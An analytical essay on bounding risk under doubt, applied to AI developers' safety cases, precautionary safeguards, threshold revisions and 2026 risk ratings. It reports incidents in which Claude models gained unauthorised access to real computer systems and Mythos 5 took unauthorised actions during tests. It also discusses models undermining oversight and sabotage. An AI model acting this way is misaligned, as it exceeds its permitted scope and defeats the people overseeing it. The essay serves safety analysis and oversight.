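In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) assume a milder worst case than certain harm if a safety claim is wrong. If a claim of one accident in a billion uses has a 99% chance of being right, and the true rate is otherwise at worst one in a thousand, the chance of an accident per use is at most about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly official assessments can fail. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that the expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong". If so, the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake matters far more early in a system's life than the accident rate it gives.

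The bound is a deliberate worst case, and treating it as a best estimate applies caution twice. Suppose the same assessor can also say that she is 90% confident the chance of harm is at most 0.01%, and 99.9% confident that it is at most 10%. If we again take the worst value in each band, now counting only the last 0.1% as certain harm, the bound falls from 1.1% to about 0.2%. A developer that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards when the chance of harm reaches 1%, so it would add them at 1.1% but not at 0.2%. The assessor's confidence in her original claim hasn't changed, and she has only given more detail about both tails.

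Safe operation also lowers the bound. In one example from the 2011 paper, an assessor starts with 99% confidence that a system fails in at most 0.05% of uses. Her bound is 1.05% at first, 0.085% after ten uses without a failure, and 0.057% after fifty. It drops quickly because a system certain to fail would have failed on the first use. But it never goes below 0.05%, because the calculation leaves out any belief that the system is safer than claimed. To lower the bound further, she has to state that belief. If she gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the bound after 1,000 uses is 0.019% instead of 0.050%.

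Researchers are still extending this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) deals with the general problem of finding the prior distribution that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit an assessor's stated beliefs.

The starting bound carries over to AI easily, but the improvement with use does not, because the calculation assumes that past uses resemble future ones and that someone notices every failure. Attackers change their methods when they learn what a model can do, and a victim may not discover a break-in for months. A thousand conversations without a reported attack are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand successful tests of a reactor's shutdown system.

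### Published cases and changing models

No developer appears to have published a safety case in 2025 or 2026 that gives a numerical confidence in its main claim. Anthropic's pilot report on Opus 4 stated its confidence only in words, and there is little else to examine. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers don't supply safety cases that their customers could build on. For their own trial, about a hypothetical robotics company using an AI coding agent, they used a 2025 Google DeepMind safety case about scheming.

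The lack of numbers is not a serious fault, because they would be so unreliable. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive view. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and found that all could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. If a developer did publish a figure, it would be more honest to give a range such as 65% to 95%, and explain its width, than to give a single figure of 70% obtained by multiplication.

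A safety case also goes out of date. Engineers in other industries maintain one from the start of development until they retire the system, and Goemans and colleagues ask for a protocol for revising theirs when the threats change. A new model version is harder to handle than a new threat, because it may undermine evidence throughout the case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a software engineer who checks a testing tool against the previous version of a system. They give that evidence zero weight for any requirement that has since changed, unless the engineer knows more about what changed. AI developers seldom know in that much detail how a new model differs from the last one, which they may have released only months before.

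Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that pressure to release quickly reduces scrutiny, and that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody at the company understands the argument. They propose that the person who approves a release write a statement of what they do and don't understand about the case, which others can test. They have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

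Under Assurance 2.0, a new defeater leaves the top claim unsupported until someone resolves it. Meanwhile, the model stays on the market unless the developer withdraws it, and the template itself lists as a defeater that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

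## Rules that apply when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer that cannot resolve a doubt about a model's safety cannot support a safety case, but it still has to decide what to do with the model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly added safeguards to models because they could not rule out that the models were dangerous, even though they had not concluded that they were.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons-planning trial

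Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The version in force in May 2025 allowed a release under ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needed stricter protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), if it reached this threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below it.

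Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get these protections. They include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, and classifiers, separate AI models that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous biology content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), none of the other six developers it examined had reported a similar trial by July 2025.

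Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. The last two columns below are calculations, not Anthropic's figures. They assume that the ± figures, which the company doesn't define, are 95% confidence intervals with normally distributed errors.

| Group | Average score | Uplift | Chance that true uplift exceeds 2.8 | Chance that it exceeds 5 |
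|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 36% | 3.3% |

The central estimate for Opus 4 was therefore in the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the uplift is about 1.6 to 5.4, which includes both of Anthropic's marks.

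The trial could hardly have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the two average scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold, and anything between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 55% and about 64%, so neither task ruled out the danger for Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic still released it under ordinary protections, noting that its scores were below 80%.

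That decision was defensible because Sonnet 4 did much worse in the planning trial and expert testers thought its improvements were too small to increase harm significantly. But it shows that "cannot rule out" was a judgement based on all the evidence, and that missing a single rule-out threshold did not automatically trigger safeguards.

Anthropic also gave less weight to some tests after its models passed the tests' danger thresholds. Both new models beat the human experts' average of 22.1% on a virology question set, but so had the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic called the test saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same problem with most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A high score on an easy test is weak evidence of danger, but a developer that discounts the test has one less way to show that its next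 model is safe.

The trial was one reason for the decision. Another was that Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to apply safeguards to its next top model even if it had not established that they were needed. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to improve them through use.

### ChatGPT agent and later OpenAI models

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code for a user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI chose as a precaution to treat it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. The threshold for High was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do so. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X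 that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI therefore probably changed its treatment more out of caution, or because of the new tools, than because of a jump in test scores. The 2025 forecasting survey had asked about this increase in risk level, so that question resolved because of a precaution rather than a finding of danger.

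OpenAI described test errors in both directions. It repeated that its results were a lower bound, but also warned that a model with web access could look up answers and score too high. OpenAI treated only the possibility of underestimating the model as a reason to add safeguards.

OpenAI soon took the same approach with the reasoning version of GPT-5, treating it as High in biology without definitive evidence. In December 2025 the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions.

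GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Readers who saw only that post could have concluded that OpenAI had confirmed the model reached the threshold, when the classification was a precaution.

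### Acting on one end of the interval

Under these rules, a developer takes the same action whether it has shown that a model is dangerous or has failed to show that it is safe. Suppose the developer adds safeguards unless the upper end of its 95% interval for uplift is below 2.8. Opus 4's interval ran from 1.6 to about 5.4, so it would get the same safeguards as a model with an interval from 4 to 6. Lowering the bottom of Opus 4's interval to 1.1 would make no difference.

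Guarding more against missed dangers than against false alarms doesn't require a belief skewed toward danger. There is a 2.5% chance that the true value lies above the upper end of a 95% interval. Under the cost-ratio rule, acting on that chance is right if a missed danger is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

The trial also allows a rough check on how Anthropic implicitly weighed missed dangers against false alarms. If danger starts at an uplift of 2.8, protecting Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4 is consistent with treating a missed danger as about 2 to 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If danger starts at 5, the range is about 29 to 140. A missed danger here means releasing a model above the threshold without enough protection, which makes an attack more likely but far from certain. Even so, 12 seems low for a risk that includes pandemics. Either Anthropic put the threshold closer to 5,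 or its other evidence about Sonnet 4 was more reassuring than the trial.

A developer can escape the rule by measuring more precisely, but this may be impractical. Anthropic would have needed about 30 times as many participants, or 250 to 300 in each group, to bring the upper end for Opus 4 below 2.8, assuming the average scores stayed the same. Even then, the trial would have measured only how well people write plans. Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that such trials leave out laboratory skill and access to materials. It had also run a laboratory study with eight participants in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude helped. But the group without Claude did surprisingly well too, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought.

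Classifiers also need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose one biology request in a million comes from a would-be attacker, and a classifier stops 95% of those requests and 0.1% of all the others. It then blocks roughly 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Some of those harmless requests might have come from people working on vaccines, so false alarms can cause lost health benefits as well as lost sales. Anthropic expects false positives to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It also exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks, which is a good way to reduce these losses as long as the vetting works.

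A developer loses customers when it refuses legitimate requests, while most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore demand stronger evidence of danger before refusing a request than society should want. A rule fixed in advance can counter that incentive if the developer can't easily change it.

### Whether anyone has lifted a precaution

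When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It doesn't appear to have done so, or to have published a final conclusion about the model. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have withdrawn any precautionary High designation after finding that a model was less dangerous than feared.

The protections have instead spread to newer models. By February 2026, Sonnet 4, from the previous May, was the most capable model that Anthropic still kept under ordinary protections. The third-party notes *CB Threat Models* report that Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed the threshold it could not rule out for Opus 4. If that judgement is right, the danger came within a year, in a different model, and the early work on safeguards was useful even if Opus 4 never needed them.

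This is also why the lack of reversals is weak evidence of bias. A developer gains little by finishing an expensive investigation of a model it is about to replace. But then nobody finds out how many precautions were unnecessary. The second check, which counts outcomes beyond each bound, can't be applied to a decision if nobody determines whether the precaution was needed. Effective safeguards make this harder still, because the absence of an attack could mean that they stopped one or that the model was never dangerous.

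A company could cheaply fix part of this problem by continuing to test a few models after release and publishing its conclusions. Laboratory trials would be especially useful, since Active Site's trial suggested that models helped people less than forecasters had expected.

### Warning levels and safety margins

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. The company sets the alert thresholds in its tests below these levels, so a model can trigger a warning without being found dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company did not conclude that either model had reached the critical level.

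An alert threshold gives a developer time to test further and prepare safeguards. Outsiders also learn more than they would from a single verdict, because they can distinguish a model near the critical level from one over it. But a company can respond to an alert with more study and leave the safeguards for later. The news site gentic.news argues that warning levels would counteract a bias toward finding that models have not crossed a threshold. That is plausible only if reaching the warning level commits the company to act.

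Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in scaling, between a tested model and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right size confidently. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Uncertainty about the right size of a margin is a poor reason to have none, and the replacement policy still required models to be "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. But outsiders can't check that requirement as they could a factor of six.

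The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has the same weakness. Developers who sign it agree to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't say how large the margin should be. The margin must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples include under-elicitation, mentioned earlier, and users getting around the safeguards.

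Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act and have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would struggle to show that a particular margin was too small, since the code sets no figure. It could more easily object if a developer had no margin or couldn't explain how it chose one.

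### Moving the research-automation threshold

A precautionary rule protects against the downside tail only while its threshold stays fixed. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such automation could speed up progress so much that safety work can't keep up.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, with a separate higher threshold for dramatic acceleration |
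| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but explicitly meaning progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress for reasons plausibly linked to automated research |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that threshold and kept one closer to the old higher level.

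The immediate loss of protection was small, although the timing looks bad. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security, which it already had, and to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. The company had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new policy required regular reports covering the same danger.

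The rewrite also ended a more important commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may become less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

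The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and says they had pushed for it for about a year because some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. If so, difficulty with Opus 4.6 can't have been the original motive, though it may have affected the timing.

The April revision settled an ambiguity by specifying a doubling of progress rather than of researchers' productivity. This is harder to satisfy because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, which also depends on things such as computing power. Anthropic said the revision clarified what it had meant all along.

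Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added another exclusion in July, for AI speedups that only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. The policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If growth in computing power slowed, so that progress without AI's help was only threefold a year, automated research could double the pace by bringing it back to ninefold. The model would still not have crossed the threshold, because overall progress would be no faster than before.

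Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and in this example the trend might continue. That fits what Anthropic wants to measure, but the slowdown could end, for example when new data centres open, and progress could then accelerate with little warning.

The burden of proof has changed too. In 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under the July wording, a model crosses the research threshold if Anthropic *determines* that it can replace the staff, or if the company observes or expects a doubling. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that AI caused the doubling, which keeps part of the old precaution. But uncertainty about whether the doubling has happened or will happen now counts against adding safeguards.

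In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the upper half of that interval is roughly lognormal, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's baseline also includes the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. But the estimate neither rules out a doubling nor establishes one, so a developer's conclusion could depend on which of the two it had to show.

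### Redefining the weapons threshold

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new version would better track the threat that concerned it. The changes moved in both directions:

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier |
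| Example of the attackers | Moderately resourced teams with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model that let an expert team work twice as fast might have crossed the old threshold, but it would not cross the new one unless it could replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. But the new threshold also covers weapons no worse than COVID-19, which the old one did not. Models seem likely to help experts work faster before they can replace them, so they will probably cross the new threshold later than they would have crossed the old one.

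According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, to be below the novel-weapons threshold but added safeguards against that threat anyway. This is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that the company narrowed the definition to avoid adding safeguards. It also means that the safeguards depended on the company's willingness to be cautious, not on the written threshold.

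### Do the rules bend toward release?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks that leading AI companies will change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to add safeguards to an obviously risky model that hasn't technically crossed the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he objects that they do so too readily, especially when a decision about a particular model is pending.

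Anthropic's record gives this some support. In October 2024 it decided that reaching an early threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently should prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards, because it no longer thought those abilities warranted them. On May 14, 2025, it excluded more kinds of company insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but the change weakened the standard days before the release of Opus 4, when Anthropic first had to meet it.

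Other changes made the rules stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. A company that starts with deliberately cautious rules should expect to loosen some as it learns more, so counting the changes in each direction can't show whether there is bias. Timing is better evidence, and several changes that made a threshold or standard easier to satisfy came within weeks of a decision they could affect.

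Outside reviewers can test a company's reasoning without judging its motives. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey on how useful the models were. The review's finding doesn't show that the risk was higher, but if a rule had required Anthropic to demonstrate safety, the inadequate support would have been enough to justify more safeguards.

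A company that revises a threshold could also assess its next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the revision had any immediate effect and, if so, which safeguards depended on the new definition. The company would have to defend any difference before release.

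## Anthropic's August 2026 risk rating and its outside reviews

Anthropic uses thresholds to decide which safeguards a model gets, and in its risk reports it rates the danger that remains with those safeguards in place. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misaligned model actions, saying it had become less certain.

### Four ratings in ten months

The series begins with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

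| Report | Most capable model covered | Risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Model 2", for internal use only | "Low" |

The April wording shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still called it "very low", and said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. By August the risk may already have been near the top of "very low", in which case a small increase would have been enough to change the rating. The reports also rate different models. Anthropic had not put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon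 filters off*, so the company knew less about its most capable model than it usually would.

The impetus came from incidents during cybersecurity tests. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during a test, after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

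The risk report came out ten days later. It attributed the higher rating to these recent disclosures, but The Next Web quotes it as saying that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

### How the report adds up the risk

The report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after mitigation. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it, for example, unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. In a claim-by-claim review, thezvi objects that this definition leaves out incidental damage by an AI pursuing some other goal. If so, the rating omits part of the downside tail.

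Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. *Known* misalignment is the kind it has reason to believe exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would show up across a broad range of inputs. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type,

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

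and the risk is the sum over the three types. Anthropic argues for the values in words:

| Type of misalignment | Chance and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to occur; no separate claim about the harm | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The formula is true by definition, so any argument has to be about its values, which are not independent. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that its oversight is strong, meaning that it would notice pervasive misalignment 95% of the time and prevent 90% of the harm. Otherwise its oversight is weak, and both figures are 20%. Averaged over the two cases, 17% of the harm would get through. But Anthropic is much more likely to miss pervasive misalignment if its oversight is weak. If such misalignment exists and has gone unnoticed, the chance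 that oversight is weak rises from 10% to 64%, and the average share of the harm that gets through rises to about 55%.

Anthropic seems to have allowed for some of this, because it calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" for this type. thezvi thinks even that is too high, since an effective response is unlikely when misalignment has escaped detection.

Anthropic also thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. As with common-cause failures in a reactor, one mistake would raise several terms at once, so the downside tail is longer than it looks when each term is judged separately.

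The sum covers only misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as sabotaging safety research or undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic argues separately that its list is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". thezvi disputes that the list is sufficient, arguing that having answers to eight dangers the company anticipated is weak evidence about a danger nobody listed.

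He also points out that the second claim sets a minimum for the overall rating, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If engineered misalignment alone poses a "low" risk, the overall rating could not have been "very low". Either Anthropic uses "low" loosely enough to include "very low", or the August rating followed from the report's own claims and needed no extra allowance for uncertainty.

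### What "low" might mean in numbers

Anthropic states its headline ratings and main claims in words, and The Next Web's long account of the change gives no figure for "very low" or "low". A probability alone would not be enough, because expected harm must be stated in a unit over a period, such as deaths per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which some readers would call low and others intolerable.

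The claims suggest roughly how large one step on the scale is. Known misalignment has "low" expected harm before mitigation, which must fall to "very low" afterwards for the total to be "very low". If "likely" mitigation removes between two thirds and nine tenths of the harm, one step down the scale reduces expected harm by a factor of 3 to 10. The August change may be a smaller increase, since a risk near a boundary can cross it by rising only slightly.

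The term for unknown pervasive misalignment could take a wide range of values. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. If Anthropic meant 10%, and mitigation would prevent half the harm, this term alone would equal a 5% chance of the full catastrophe. If it meant 0.1%, the term would equal a 0.05% chance. These two reasonable readings of the same words differ by a factor of 100, which is much larger than the step from "very low" to "low".

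The first two of the four checks don't work on a rating like this, because it has no interval and no outcome to compare it with. The third check requires only the direction in which the rating moved.

### Whether doubt should raise an expected value

An expected value already averages over the assessor's uncertainty, so it seems odd to find that the expected harm is very low and then raise the rating because of uncertainty.

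The two statements are compatible if "very low" describes the risk assuming the argument is sound. Suppose the expected harm is 1 unit if the argument is sound and 100 units if it isn't. The overall expected harm is about 2 units if there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and about 6 units if there is a 5% chance. It triples even though the estimate that assumes a sound argument is still 1 unit, much as widening an interval raised the mean task length in the earlier example.

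On a less favourable reading, Anthropic had already allowed for the chance that its argument was wrong and then added a margin. In thezvi's account of that last step, the report's claims imply a very low risk, which Anthropic calls "low" out of "an abundance of caution". If so, a reader who took the rating as an estimate and applied her own safety margin would be adding a second margin to Anthropic's.

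The incidents favour the first reading. They were new evidence, especially about how much Anthropic fails to notice, although The Next Web describes the change as reflecting uncertainty and not new evidence. As thezvi points out, the company learned of the three break-ins only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

This matters because much of the argument depends on Anthropic not having seen severe misalignment. Suppose Anthropic had started with a 5% chance that a model was severely misaligned, and had been 95% sure that it would have noticed by now. Having noticed nothing, it should lower the chance to about 0.26%. If it then learns that it would have noticed only 80% of the time, the chance rises to about 1.04%, roughly four times as high, even though nobody has observed anything new about the model's goals. Doubt about detection also tends to raise the risk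 estimate, because someone who is 95% sure of noticing a problem can have underestimated their chance of noticing by at most five points but can have overestimated it by much more.

There was a reasonable case for leaving the rating unchanged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so by its account the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment. The decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to Mythos 5's review of the draft, which The Next Web quotes.

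thezvi supports the higher rating. He says he would choose "low" even if he broadly accepted every claim and Anthropic had rated engineered misalignment "very low", because the whole model of the risk might be wrong. That seems right, and it is a reason to believe that the expected harm is higher. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had said so, instead of telling readers that its arguments still supported the old rating.

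Greater uncertainty has not lowered the misalignment rating in any of the four reports. Since the ratings started near the bottom of the scale, a better test is whether the rating falls when uncertainty shrinks. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other incidents as severe as those it already knew about.

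That is less reassuring because four incidents were known by then. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before the February report rated the risk "very low". On Anthropic's usual schedule, the next report is due by mid-February 2027. If uncertainty counts in both directions, that report should either lower the rating or explain which doubts remain.

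### A gap in the biological safeguards

Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, this time retroactively. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February report. It now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it had reported.

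It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This finding is less reassuring if Sonnet 5 failed to flag many harmful conversations.

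Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. It raised the February rating anyway because a rating describes what could have happened, given the safeguards in place, and the company had overestimated those safeguards. It also wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the same reasoning as in the misalignment rating, and here too the evidence pointed in one direction, because an undiscovered gap in the safeguards can only mean that more harm gets through than the company believed.

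This is also one of the few cases where a developer has corrected a published rating, which in this case had understated the danger. One correction is not enough to tell how often such errors occur, and Anthropic had much more reason to look for missing safeguards than for safeguards that worked better than it thought.

### Research automation: less confidence, same rating

According to an independent blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR had summarised the February conclusion as "very low". If both descriptions refer to the same quantity, this rating rose too.

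SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not reached its threshold of doubling the pace of progress but was "less confident" of this than before. According to the public report, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the more detailed private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

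The public wording left out both the upper tail and Anthropic's reason for discounting it, which is an unusual kind of one-sided reporting. If a forecaster thinks her estimate is probably too high, it isn't her median, and she should lower it until she no longer thinks so. But if Anthropic thought its estimate was only modestly more likely to be too high than too low, a doubling was still not unlikely. For example, if it saw a 60% chance that the true speed-up was below its estimate, there was still an almost 40% chance that the true speed-up was 2 or more.

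*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. (Mowshowitz writes the thezvi blog, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.) If both figures refer to the same measure, Anthropic published an upper bound in August and a lower bound in late September, but no central estimate in either document.

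Unlike the misalignment rating, this rating did not rise when confidence fell. This is partly because a wider interval barely changes the chance of having crossed a threshold when the estimate is just below it. But a threefold speed-up would probably be much more dangerous than a twofold one, so greater uncertainty should have raised the expected harm at least a little.

It may have done so without reaching the next word on the scale. A company may also find it easier to add caution when the result is still called "low" than when the next word up would alarm people. There is no direct evidence of this, but a scale in words can't rule it out. Published figures would let readers see whether Anthropic had made a similar allowance in both cases.

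### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Three more reviews followed in 2026, with different levels of access.

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because of the staff survey's sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Both errors made the risk look smaller.

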